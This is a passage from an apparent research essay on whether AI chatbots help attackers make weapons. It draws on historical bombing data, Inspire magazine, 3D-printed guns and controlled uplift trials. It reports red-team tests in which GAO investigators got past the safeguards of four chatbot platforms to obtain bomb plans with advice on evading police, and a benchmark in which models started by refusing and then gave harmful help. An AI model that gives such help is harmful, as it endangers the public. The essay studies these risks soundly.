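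Half is probably too high. People approach fellow extremists for explosives, money and volunteers as well as for answers, and Strom and colleagues give the example of a request for help acquiring explosives. Relatives and acquaintances often notice a change in someone who has never asked them for advice. The alleged California plotters wanted more people and had publicized their views, so a more knowledgeable chatbot wouldn't have kept the informant out. The second channel matters most for a plotter who lacks only knowledge and would otherwise have asked a person for it. The three men in Ohio who asked an undercover FBI source to train them nearly fit this description.

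### Conversations that leave a record

A plotter who asks a chatbot instead of a comrade may still leave evidence. A company that runs the model on its own computers can scan conversations automatically, have staff review those its software flags, and report the most serious to the police. Investigators can also obtain stored conversations after an arrest or an attack, and these may show a suspect's intent much more clearly than a shopping receipt would.

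Chat records can be useful in court, but whether they help prevent an attack depends on what the company does with them. Before the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, OpenAI's systems automatically flagged the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT, much as the Norwegian customs list had flagged Breivik. Futurism's *Keystone Kash* reports that the company's leaders debated whether to tell the police but didn't.

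Reporting every flagged user wouldn't work either. Imagine a chatbot with 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning attacks. A filter that caught 90% of the plotters and wrongly flagged one in 10,000 other users would produce 90 real warnings and about 10,000 false ones. More than 99% of the people it flagged would be novelists, worried parents, angry teenagers and others with no plan to hurt anyone. Reporting them all would invade their privacy and give the police thousands of useless leads, so staff have to read the conversations and decide which users to report. A friend who calls the police usually knows the person well enough to tell a dark joke from a threat.

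Chatbot conversations have one advantage over most automatic alerts. A list of chemical purchases contains names and products, while a long conversation may contain a target, a date and a motive. That is close to the precise information about specific plots that Dahl found most useful. This helps only if a company can see the conversation, employs people to assess it and is willing to report it.

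AI's effect on detection will therefore differ from one plotter to another. Someone like Breivik, who kept his plans to himself, could become easier to catch, because consulting a company's chatbot would create a record where none existed before. A plotter who asks a chatbot instead of a fellow extremist could become harder to catch, because the extremist might have been an informant and the company might not call the police.

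## What happened when weapon instructions became easy to find before?

Instructions for making weapons became much easier to find at least four times before ChatGPT, with the arrival of cheap printed manuals in the 1970s, the internet in the 1990s, al-Qaeda's English-language magazine *Inspire* in 2010 and files for 3D-printed guns in 2013. Each can serve as a natural experiment, meaning a change that researchers can study but did not arrange. All four are imperfect because most people gained access at about the same time, leaving no comparison group, and because laws, policing and motives were also changing. Still, if easy instructions multiplied attacks, there should be a large increase after at least one of these changes.

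### Manuals and the 1997 report to Congress

*The Anarchist Cookbook*, a 1971 paperback with bomb-making instructions, reportedly sold more than two million copies. Small publishers sold dozens of similar titles by mail order and at gun shows. The instructions began to reach people with no military training and no friends in mining or demolition, many of them teenagers.

Congress considered a ban on teaching bomb-making after the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995. Someone had reportedly posted instructions for a similar bomb online within hours of the attack. That June the Senate unanimously approved an amendment by Senator Dianne Feinstein that would have banned such teaching if the teacher intended or knew that a crime was likely to follow. Negotiators from the two chambers removed the amendment from the final bill. Congress instead told the Attorney General to study how easy the instructions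 were to get, how much terrorists had used them and whether the Constitution allowed a ban.

The US Department of Justice (1997) reported that anyone who wanted bomb-making instructions could easily get them. A cursory search of the Library of Congress found at least 50 publications, and a single website offered more than 110 texts. *Reader's Digest* had described the bombs that killed a federal judge and a lawyer, and a suspect in Kansas admitted to investigators that he had copied them from that description.

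The evidence that bombers used such material was weaker. The department listed cases in which police had found manuals in suspects' homes, and treated possession as strong circumstantial evidence of use. That inference is convincing for an Oklahoma group that was following a manual when the FBI arrested its members in 1995. It is less convincing for the 1993 World Trade Center bombing. Investigators found manuals copied from American books after that attack, but Ramzi Yousef, who led the plot, had attended a training camp in Afghanistan and may not have needed them.

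The report's only count came from ATF, which identified at least 30 bombings and four attempted bombings between 1985 and June 1996 in which investigators recovered instructions that the suspects had got from the internet. The FBI recorded about 15,800 actual and attempted bombings with explosives from 1985 to 1995, so the 34 cases amount to roughly 0.2% of them. The true share was surely higher, because many bombings are never solved. Most Americans, though, were not yet online. The department noted that bombings had almost quadrupled between 1984 and 1994 but said it had no data on how much of the increase, if any, came from the spread of instructions.

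It nevertheless recommended a slightly narrower version of Feinstein's ban, covering people who intend their instructions to help someone commit a crime or who know that a particular recipient plans one. Congress later passed such a law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online*. Publishing instructions for the general public stayed legal in most circumstances because the First Amendment protects it. The manuals remained easy to find, so the law is unlikely to explain what happened to bombings afterwards.

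### Fifty years of American bombings

The table counts bombings in which an explosive device went off, leaving out firebombs and failures where the records allow. The FBI figures come from the Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics' *Bombing incidents known to police* (1996). Later figures come from ATF and its United States Bomb Data Center, except the 2021 figure, which comes from 24/7 Wall St.'s *How Many Bombings Your State Had Last Year* (2022).

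| Year | Bombings | Per million residents | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 1,088 | 5.0 | FBI |
| 1983 | 442 | 1.9 | FBI |
| 1994 | 1,916 | 7.3 | FBI |
| 2004 | 655 | 2.2 | ATF |
| 2021 | 381 | 1.1 | ATF |
| 2025 | 254 | 0.7 | ATF |

These figures are weak evidence about the printed manuals, because the FBI's series starts in 1972, a year after *The Anarchist Cookbook* came out. Bombings rose by about half in the next three years and then fell by more than half by 1983, while the books stayed on sale. One likely reason for the fall is that there were fewer militants. *How To Make Sense Of This Week's Mail Bombs* (Koerth-Baker, 2018) notes that left-wing groups dominated American terrorism in the 1970s. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the 1977 edition of the FBI's *Uniform Crime Reports* described bombs as most often used by disgruntled individuals to take revenge on personal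 enemies, and homes were the most common target.

Bombings then more than quadrupled between 1983 and 1994, which looks more like what people feared from easy instructions. But the steepest jump came between 1990 and 1991, when the World Wide Web barely existed. The FBI had also broadened its definition in 1990 to include some accidental explosions, and a different part of the bureau had been collecting the reports since 1988.

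Most of the people behind the increase in bombings weren't terrorists. The National Research Council's *Containing the Threat from Illegal Bombings* (1998) found that juveniles were responsible for 76% of the 1995 bombings in which police identified anyone. About 43% of that year's bombs were aimed at mailboxes and other private property, and did less than $100 of damage on average. Bombings and attempted bombings nearly tripled between 1985 and 1995, but deaths didn't rise: 28 people died in 1985 and 25 in 1995, excluding the Oklahoma City bombing. Manuals and early online texts may well have encouraged some of these young bombers. In 1996, two children in Massachusetts, aged 11 and 14, badly burned themselves while following instructions from the internet.

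Then the internet reached nearly everyone, and recorded bombings fell. The FBI's *1998 Bombing Incidents* (1999) reports 2,300 incidents, including firebombs and attempts. ATF's closest equivalent figure for 2004 is 1,028. Part of the drop may come from the change of agency, and nobody can tell how much of it was real, because ATF depends on voluntary reports from state and local police.

The change of agency doesn't explain the later decline, since ATF's own count fell by 61% between 2004 and 2025. Missing data is also unlikely to explain the whole fall since 1994, because ATF would have to be missing about seven of every eight bombings for the true number to still be as high as it was that year. ATF warns that less open-source reporting and changed procedures may have contributed to the latest drop in explosives incidents overall, so the exact size of the decline is uncertain.

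### What the fall rules out

The internet could have made bombings slightly more common while other changes outweighed its effect, but a large increase would have needed an implausibly large offset. If the spread of instructions had tripled the number of bombings, everything else would have had to cut them by about 96% to bring the count down from 1,916 to 254. The rate of violent crime in the United States only roughly halved over the same period.

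Police and the FBI also paid far more attention to bomb plots after 2001, and they stop most terrorist plots before an attempt. Teenagers may have found other things to do. Scarcer materials could have contributed to the earlier fall, because mines were replacing dynamite with bulk explosives delivered by truck, leaving fewer sticks for thieves to steal. Scarcity explains the fall after 1994 less well, because most bombers by then used products that have remained on sale.

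If better instructions made better bombs, the share of bombs that exploded should also have grown. Of the explosive devices the FBI counted as actual or attempted bombings, 80% exploded in 1973–76 and 81% in 1992–95. The ATF figure for 2004–06 is 85%. The increase may be real, or the two agencies may have recorded failures differently, but it is small either way. These devices were simple, and many were pranks. They worked more often than the terrorist bombs in federal cases, about 55% of which succeeded.

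We can learn much less from the national count about the few people who want to kill on a large scale. The Oklahoma City bombing was one of 1,979 actual and attempted explosive bombings in 1995, but it caused 87% of that year's bombing deaths. A source of instructions that enabled one more such attack every decade would barely change the count of bombings but would greatly increase the number of deaths. In 2025, ATF's count of bombings fell by 15%, but ISD found that extremist attacks and disrupted plots in the United States rose by 27%.

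So the American record is good evidence that public instructions don't lead to many more bombings, but weak evidence about whether they help a rare, determined attacker. *Inspire* is a better test of that because its editors wrote for such people.

### *Inspire*

Al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen launched the magazine *Inspire* in mid-2010. Bomb-making instructions were already plentiful, but much of the jihadist material was in Arabic and hard for a beginner to follow. *Inspire* offered short instructions in plain English, alongside articles urging readers to attack at home without joining a group. Its intended reader was a sympathiser in the West with no contacts and little chance of reaching a training camp.

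Readers of the bomb instructions in *Inspire* magazine soon appeared in court. In July 2011, after a report from gun shop staff, police in Killeen, Texas, arrested a soldier who planned to bomb a restaurant popular with troops. They found the magazine's bomb article among his belongings. That November, police in New York arrested a man who, prosecutors said, was building bombs from the magazine's instructions. He was working in an informant's flat, so it is hard to know how far he would have got alone.

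Prosecutors have also linked the magazine to attacks that went ahead. The worst bombing among them was at the Boston Marathon in 2013. In 2015, two attackers shot 14 people dead in San Bernardino, California. One of the attackers had studied *Inspire* with a friend years earlier. The attackers also left a bomb at the scene, but it didn't explode. In September 2016, a bomb in the Chelsea district of New York injured about 30 people but killed no one. Investigators found copies of *Inspire* on the bomber's laptop.

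A copy of *Inspire* on a laptop is weak evidence that the owner used its instructions. The owner may have read the magazine for its religious arguments, or collected it and never opened it. In 2012 a London court jailed a woman for possessing two editions, although the judge accepted that she had wanted to understand the terrorism case against her brothers. A device that resembles the published one is better evidence of use, and a confession is better still. But even a confession doesn't show what the bomber would have done without *Inspire*, since one website had already offered more than a hundred similar texts in the 1990s.

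US federal cases from 2009 to 2024 include only about 12 successful terrorist bombings across all ideologies. Even if *Inspire* had been indispensable to all of them, which it certainly wasn't, the magazine would have added fewer than one successful bombing a year. Some of whatever it did add probably came from persuasion. The magazine offered both a reason to attack and a method, so we can't tell from its cases how much the method alone would have added.

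*Inspire* returned in late 2023 after a long gap. *Countering terrorist propaganda in the age of AI* (Cosgrove, Livermore and colleagues, 2026) reports that the magazine's June 2025 edition called for the assassination of American political leaders, and that an edition in early 2026 urged readers in the West to acquire bomb-making materials. That edition also glorified the men who brought home-made bombs to Bondi Beach, though none of the bombs detonated.

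Cosgrove and colleagues argue that pairing propaganda with instructions removes barriers to attack and shortens the time between radicalisation and violence. Their opening examples don't establish this. One is the New Orleans truck attack, which they describe as a bombing although neither of the attacker's bombs exploded. Their claim about speed is stronger, because a reader who finds the motive and the method in one place has less time to lose interest.

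### Files for 3D-printed guns

In May 2013 the American group Defense Distributed put the files for a plastic single-shot pistol online. People downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days before the State Department had the group take them down, and copies have circulated ever since. Unlike a manual, a gun file also controls the machine that makes the part, so it replaces some of the skill that a gunsmith acquires by practice. The people with most to gain were therefore those with no workshop training in places where guns are hard to buy.

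For years after the first files for printing guns appeared in 2013, very little seemed to happen. In 2020, police in 20 American cities with continuous records recovered only 32 printed guns. By 2024 the number had reached 325, according to WYSU's *Thousands of guns are found at crime scenes* (2025), an increase of nearly 80% a year. The figures come from Everytown, which campaigns for gun control, and some of the growth may reflect police learning to recognise printed guns. Printed guns were still a small fraction of the guns police recovered.

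The early designs were crude, and getting good results from a home printer took patience. Most Americans could more easily buy a better gun from a shop. WYSU quotes an advocate who says that printed guns have spread fastest where gun laws are strongest and have mattered less where guns are easy to obtain. Printed guns, like zip guns, therefore serve as substitutes where conventional guns are hard to get.

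The Small Arms Survey's *The growing and multifaceted global threat* (2024) reports that printers then became cheaper. Over the same period, designs became more reliable and began to include semi-automatic guns, and enthusiasts could easily share information and expertise online. In Quebec, printed guns made up about 1% of the seized guns that the forensic laboratory examined each year from 2016 to 2022, and 14% in 2023. A few large seizures could explain part of that increase. New Zealand Police's *One before the courts after hundreds of illegal 3D printed firearms* (2026) reports that in October 2026 police near Christchurch seized five printers, hundreds of printed parts and five working printed guns from what they called a syndicate.

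The closest precedent is the kit-built "ghost gun", an untraceable gun that people assemble from parts bought online. Police in the United States seized 1,758 privately made guns in 2016 and 19,344 in 2021, most of them apparently built from kits. In The Daily Record's *Gun safety advocates warn of surge in untraceable 3D-printed weapons in US* (2025), an Everytown official said the growth in printed guns felt "very familiar".

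If so, the growth may also be reversible. Kriegstein (2026), in *NYC ghost gun seizures remain below their recent peak*, reports that New York police had seized 304 ghost guns of all kinds by 10 August in 2024, 168 by that date in 2025 and 199 by that date in 2026. The police credit enforcement, lawsuits against sellers and restrictions on shipments for the overall decline, but say that printed guns are still increasing. That makes sense, because suing companies that sell kits doesn't stop people from printing guns from files. New York legislators are considering a requirement that printers block common gun parts.

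More printed guns have not yet led to more shootings. New York officials reported record-low shootings in the first part of 2026, and ghost guns made up about 6% of the guns police seized there. Most people who carry printed guns would probably have carried something else otherwise.

Extremists have taken an interest in printed guns, but the public cases are few and mixed. The guns that failed repeatedly in the 2019 Halle attack included printed parts. In 2022 police in southern Brazil seized a printed semi-automatic weapon from a neo-Nazi cell. Cosgrove and colleagues describe the late-2024 arrest of an American serviceman for selling printed machine-gun components meant for an al-Qaeda-inspired attack. These cases don't suggest that printing has made extremist shootings common, but in two, people were trying to obtain weapons more capable than a single-shot pistol.

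The best-known shooting linked to a printed gun killed one person. On 4 December 2024, Luigi Mangione shot Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, outside a hotel in Manhattan. Police said the pistol they found on him five days later was partly 3D-printed. He pleaded guilty to federal stalking charges in August 2026, and the judge set his sentencing for 18 December (Feuerherd and Max, 2026, *Luigi Mangione enters guilty plea in NYC federal court*).

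The Mangione case shows that a partly printed gun can kill one person at close range, as the home-made gun in Nara did. It is poor evidence of uplift from gun files, because nothing public suggests that Mangione could not get a factory-made gun.

### Does a chatbot belong in this series?

The best argument for treating AI differently is that all four earlier sources gave every user the same thing. A manual offered no further help to a reader who got stuck, and a printer's owner gets no explanation when a part comes out badly. A chatbot, like a human mentor, can answer questions and fit its advice to the user. Cosgrove and colleagues imagine a "virtual planner" that guides a lone attacker through every stage. If past attackers failed because they had nobody to ask, then half a century of failures with manuals is weak evidence about what people could do with help from a chatbot.

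People have been able to ask strangers for help with making weapons for decades. In August 1996 someone on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, asked how to make a military explosive, and a stranger posted an answer the next day. Jihadists ran an explosives course with homework in 2011, and printed-gun enthusiasts have long helped one another. American bombings fell during most of the years when anyone with a modem could ask strangers questions, so having no one to ask can't have been the main obstacle for would-be bombers.

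That reply is persuasive about bombings in general, most of which took little skill. It is weaker for the few people attempting something difficult, because the answers they could get were often bad. The stranger on Usenet warned that the task was probably beyond anyone working in a kitchen. Another user complained that same month that a recipe from the group had nearly blown his arms off, and he was mocked in response. Such people also had to ask in public and trust whoever replied. A competent chatbot willing to help would be a much better adviser, although its developer might be able to read the conversation.

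Printed guns complicate the reply further. They are the only one of the four cases in which use clearly grew, and this happened when good designs, cheap machines and helpful experts were all available at once. Expert help may therefore matter most when a machine can do much of the skilled work, and no household machine does that for bombs.

Printed guns spread slowly at first, which is also a reason not to read too much into the first few years of chatbots. In the seventh year after the files appeared, police in those 20 cities were still finding fewer than three printed guns a month. ChatGPT had been out for four years in November 2026.

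## What do controlled tests show that AI adds?

Researchers may need years of crime figures to tell whether chatbots have led to more attacks, but they can test models and their users now. The easiest tests record a model's answers to questions about weapons. Harder tests compare the written work of people with and without AI, and the hardest compare how well people do hands-on tasks with and without it. Only tests with a comparison group can measure uplift, and most of those so far have been about biology.

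### What models will say

Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) describes a benchmark of 27 models in which about a third of responses gave usable help beyond what a web search would easily find. The models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of responses, they began by refusing but then supplied the material, so scoring only the opening words would overestimate the models' safety.

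The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about acquiring firearms. Guns have killed more people per attack than bombs, so developers who want to prevent deaths may have their priorities reversed, although many questions about buying a gun are innocent.

This benchmark compares AI with web search, but Tech Against Terrorism describes no group of people who looked for the same material with a search engine. The "third" therefore depends on someone's judgement of what a search would have found. The organisation calls its result a conservative floor because it asked only single questions, in English, about 26 of the 151 uses it has identified. That is reasonable for a measure of harmful output, since a longer conversation might produce more. But the result isn't a floor for uplift, because a usable answer may not enable anyone to do anything new.

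GAO's covert tests in spring 2026 came closer to what a plotter would do, because investigators worked with each platform for up to 12 hours and ended with a complete plan. They got past the safeguards on all four platforms, which the companies say they have since improved. According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), the investigators consulted a bomb squad commander about the results. Both bomb plans included advice on avoiding police attention, so they are relevant to detection as well as technical skill.

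GAO randomly assigned each platform a scenario, either a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid, but this didn't create a comparison group of planners without AI. ABC News reports that the investigators ran each platform once. Four successes in four attempts show that success is possible, but at 95% confidence the true success rate could be as low as 40%.

GAO says the platforms do in hours what would take a person weeks or months to research by hand. It measured the hours but does not describe timing anyone doing the research by hand, so the weeks or months are an estimate.

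### Exam questions

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared how people performed with and without AI. The 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. They worked on difficult problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants, from fields such as English and philosophy, alternated between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, mostly did one coding task each, with or without AI. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

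Accuracy rose by a factor of about three and a half, from about 5% with the internet alone to about 17% with AI. Zhang and colleagues describe the AI group as 4.16 times more accurate, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the figure, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers per wrong answer in each group. The effect is large, and chance is a very unlikely explanation, since the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87.

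On one virology test, novices with AI scored 28%, compared with 5% for novices without it and 22% for experts who had the internet but no AI. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and couldn't consult colleagues, so the result doesn't show that a novice with a chatbot could replace a virologist.

AI models working alone often did better than the novices using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% by itself, while novices with AI scored 25%. The novices apparently ignored good answers or asked poor questions, so uplift on written tasks could grow as users become more skilled, even if the models stay the same.

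AI gave no advantage on one long virology task for which both groups received the published paper describing the method they needed. Participants without AI scored 58%, compared with 53% for those with it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that finding the paper was the hard part, and that handing it out removed that difficulty. If they are right, some of AI's advantage on other tasks came from help finding the right source, which a good manual or a librarian could also have provided. The evidence is weak because participants received incomplete instructions for this task and some models refused to help.

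AI may also have helped by catching mistakes. Zhang and colleagues estimate that AI made people 37 percentage points more likely to correct a major error in a response, with a margin of error from 6 to 67 points. They suggest that these corrections account for more of the gain than AI's explanations do. The estimate relies on judgements made by an AI system. Still, correcting mistakes is something a mentor can do that a manual can't, so the finding somewhat supports the view that a chatbot can do part of a mentor's job.

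### Attack plans

Writing an attack plan is closer to a plotter's work than answering exam questions is. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a frontier model before its release. Researchers from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights asked people with little or no training in the relevant science to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. The paper describes the usable entries as both "participants" and "red teams", but each entry was most likely one person. It gives the total as 527, although its group sizes add up to 531.

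One group planned for a day with a search engine and a second group planned with the model. A third group planned with a search engine, then returned on another day to revise the plan with the model's help. This design let Gupta and colleagues measure how much the model helped people write a plan from scratch and how much it helped them improve an existing one. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which involved AI.

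Developers set thresholds for this kind of uplift when deciding whether to release a model. In this study, an improvement counted as "material" only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the grading scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this threshold. Amazon then trained the model further and tightened its filters, and the model no longer exceeded the threshold in a repeat test.

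Fluent, accurate text is a poor guide to uplift, as the chemical plans show. Experts rated the model's teaching expert-level for 69% of the chemical plans and 68% of the radiological ones, but the model produced no material technical improvement in the chemical plans. Either people could already find what they needed with a search engine, or they couldn't make use of the better teaching. A test like Tech Against Terrorism's, which scores only the answers, would probably have given the two fields similar scores.

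The experts also thought most of the plans would fail. The more pessimistic panel in each field gave the average AI-assisted plan a 7% to 23% chance of getting as far as delivering the weapon or material. Nobody carried out any plan, so these estimates are opinions about feasibility, like GAO's.

These results are hard to reconcile with GAO's estimate that AI saves weeks or months of planning. Gupta and colleagues gave people six hours to write a plan. If AI saved weeks, the plans from people with only a search engine should have been clearly worse, but in three of the four fields the difference fell short of the threshold. The model in the study may have been weaker than the four platforms GAO tested, or GAO's investigators may have been better at getting help from AI than ordinary volunteers. GAO may also have overestimated how long a person needs without AI.

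Earlier studies of written plans mostly found smaller effects. Gupta and colleagues list a RAND trial in which models from summer 2023 made no significant difference to teams planning biological attacks, and a 2025 Anthropic test in which people using Claude Opus 4 did about 2.5 times as well as a control group. The two results suggest that uplift grew, but they don't show how fast, because the studies used different tasks and scoring and the Anthropic test had only eight to ten people per group.

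### Eight weeks in a laboratory

By early 2025, the AI model o3 was beating 94% of expert virologists at troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But nobody knew whether such a model could help a beginner do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do (METR, 2026). A researcher from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, helped the non-profit Active Site run a trial to find out.

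*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 people, most of them undergraduates, to work with the internet alone or with the internet and AI. The volunteers spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory between June and August 2025. They worked on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Staff gave them goals and safety training but no instructions. The internet-only group could use videos, textbooks and old forum discussions, but could not use AI or contact anyone who could help.

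The main outcome was whether a person completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the harmless virus.

| | Internet alone | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| What the researchers had assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| What experts and skilled forecasters had predicted | 12.0% | 27.0% |
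| Grew cells successfully | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Grew cells successfully, among those who attended nearly every session | 62.5% | 79.7% |

People with AI were 0.79 times as likely to complete the core tasks as people without it (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The trial is consistent with effects ranging from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half.

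The interval is wide because few people in either group succeeded. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". That conclusion is fair if "large" means what the planners and forecasters expected, which was more than a twofold increase. The trial can't rule out a moderate effect that would still matter for safety.

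The secondary findings mostly favoured AI. People with AI grew cells successfully about six days sooner on average, and in fewer attempts. Hong and colleagues also broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI got that far. After seeing the results, they combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

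The difference in cell growth has a p-value of 0.059 among all participants and 0.025 among those who attended nearly every session. Neither meets the threshold of 0.005 that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends for new causal claims. Someone who would rather raise a false alarm than miss a dangerous effect still has good reason to take the secondary findings seriously, particularly because so many of the steps show a difference in the same direction.

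### Why the advantage shrank

AI made novices about 3.5 times as accurate on written tasks but, by the best estimate, only about 1.4 times as successful in the laboratory. The difference is probably real, although the two studies had different volunteers and tasks. Converted to the same kind of ratio, the confidence interval for the written study is roughly 2.4 to 5.3, which barely overlaps the laboratory study's range.

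Laboratory work has extra steps that AI can't do for the user, but this explains less than it seems to, because extra steps can make uplift harder to detect without reducing the ratio between success rates with and without AI. Suppose a project needs a sound plan and then skilled work, and AI raises the share of beginners with a sound plan from 20% to 60%. If one in ten of those with a sound plan can do the work, the share who finish rises from 2% to 6%. That is still a threefold increase, but the difference has shrunk from 40 percentage points to four, which a trial of 153 people would probably not detect.

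The ratio falls if people without AI have other ways to catch up. A beginner whose cells die knows that something went wrong and can try again, but an exam question doesn't give that feedback. The laboratory volunteers had up to 156 hours, unlimited attempts and access to videos. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Watching someone handle a dish of cells may convey tacit knowledge that a written answer can't.

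More than half of the group without AI learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher. This supports *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), which argues that security experts rely too much on attackers' lack of laboratory experience. It also means that AI had less room to help, because many of its users would have managed without it. Where tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier than people assume, the danger without AI is greater and AI can add less to it.

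The AI also gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) studied the volunteers' conversations and notebooks for the DNA task, the only one of the five in which the AI group did no better. Before the practical work, volunteers had to choose components from a supplied set and decide how to join them, which they could do on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 AI users who requested materials as having chosen correctly. But many had asked for extra components and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 of the 60 began their last attempt with a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 succeeded.

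Of the 60 people, 31 failed before their manual skill could make a difference. If they had all chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same rate as the others, about 25 people would have finished instead of 12. The true number would probably be lower, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at the practical work. Still, the reanalysis shows that a lack of correct information can easily look like a lack of practice. The record of bombers who taught themselves from bad manuals is also unclear about which of the two caused their failures.

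It was also hard for beginners to notice that the advice was wrong. Hong and colleagues found that AI users became less confident that it was helpful between the second week and the eighth, while people without AI became more confident that it would have helped them. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine. People who used AI more didn't do better at growing cells.

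*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete novices because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. A trial of beginners could therefore understate how much AI would help a plotter with some relevant education. But such a plotter would also be more capable without AI, as the Norwegian bomber was, so it isn't obvious whose chances of success AI would raise most.

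### From the models of 2025 to those of late 2026

The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and its volunteers had GPT-5 for only the last two weeks. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held people back, and that they handle badly written questions better. They expect future trials to find more uplift. This is reasonable, because bad advice was one cause of failure and is a problem that better models can fix.

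Newer models still have trouble with other parts of laboratory work. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real projects and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. They were good at interpreting earlier results but rarely chose the right next step, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the relevant knowledge. Unlike an expert, a beginner usually couldn't supply such a hint. However, these research decisions had no published answer, so they were harder than helping someone follow an established procedure.

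The null result of 2025 is therefore weak evidence of the most that a current model could add. The upper limit of 2.62 applies to models now more than a year old and to people with four hours of training in how to use them. However, the trial ran with the developers' automatic safety filters switched off, so someone using a well-guarded public chatbot might have received less help.

The results for the group without AI will stay useful for longer. They show how far beginners get with the internet alone, and a new trial could use that baseline for planning even if it needed its own control group. The forecasts in the table show why it is valuable to measure this. Experts and skilled forecasters were wrong about both the baseline and the uplift. They predicted an unaided success rate about 80% higher than the real one, and expected AI to more than double it.

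Even a large effect in a future trial wouldn't translate directly into harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters said that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, they would consider a human-caused outbreak twice as likely. They evidently thought other obstacles would limit the added risk. Their predictions for the original trial were too high, so this estimate is best read as a guess about the direction of the change in risk.

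### Why guns and bombs remain untested

All 11 human uplift studies that Gupta and colleagues list cover biology or other CBRN weapons. No public trial appears to have tested whether AI helps people make improvised guns or bombs. Governments may have run secret tests, but outsiders can't use the results.

Part of the reason is that developers and their funders worry most about weapons that could kill thousands. Bomb-making trials are also harder to run. Biologists can use a harmless virus that demands many of the same skills as a dangerous one, but building a harmless bomb wouldn't show whether someone could make one that explodes. A realistic trial would risk injuring volunteers and teach them a skill that ethics boards wouldn't want to spread. Attackers could also learn from the published results where to ask for help.

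Researchers could instead give beginners an ordinary workshop task, such as welding a joint that holds a set weight or building a working hand pump. The task would have to require both knowledge that people can get from text and skills they can learn only by practice. Researchers could record how many people finish, how long they take, how often they start again and which mistakes AI helps them correct. If the volunteers also wrote a plan beforehand, researchers could compare how much AI improves the plans with how much it improves the finished work.

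Such a trial should have more than two groups, which could work with a search engine, a good manual, a chatbot, and an experienced welder who answers questions by telephone. Comparing the chatbot with the manual would test Kenney's view that practical skill doesn't pass easily through text. Comparing the chatbot with the welder would test whether AI can fill the role of the distant instructor who Stenersen thought was missing. The existing trials can't settle that disagreement, because none had a group with a human mentor.

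The trial would also have to be large. If 10% of beginners succeed with a search engine, researchers would need about 330 people in each group for a 95% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. That is more than four times as many as in the laboratory trial. An easier task would require fewer people but would leave less room for improvement. If half of the beginners succeed unaided, even a perfect adviser can only double the success rate. Researchers would learn more from testing several tasks of varying difficulty than from testing one.

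A workshop trial would still leave out much of what stops attackers. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, and they warn that their results don't show whether anyone could set up a laboratory alone. Volunteers welding in a supervised workshop don't have to find suppliers, hide the work from their families or fear arrest, and they can try again after a mistake that might kill a bomb-maker. Because they have already agreed to take part, the trial would also miss any effect AI has on how many people decide to start.

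## What have attackers obtained from AI so far?

The plots and attacks of 2025 and 2026 can show which obstacles AI affects outside a laboratory, although much of the evidence comes from police press conferences or from charges that no court has tested. For each case, it helps to ask what the person used AI for, what he could already do, which bottleneck (the step at which most attempts end) AI affected, and what happened.

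### Four bombing cases

| Case | Reported use of AI | What the attacker already had | Bottleneck AI may have eased | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | Questions about explosives, ammunition and fireworks law | A career in the special forces | Time spent on research | Attacker shot himself, seven people had minor injuries |
| Palm Springs, May 2025 | Research on powerful explosions | Allegedly, a partner who supplied chemicals and practised with him | Instructions | Bomber died, four people injured |
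| New York, June 2025 | Help with making bombs, by the suspect's own reported account | Unclear | Instructions | At least seven bombs alleged, nobody hurt |
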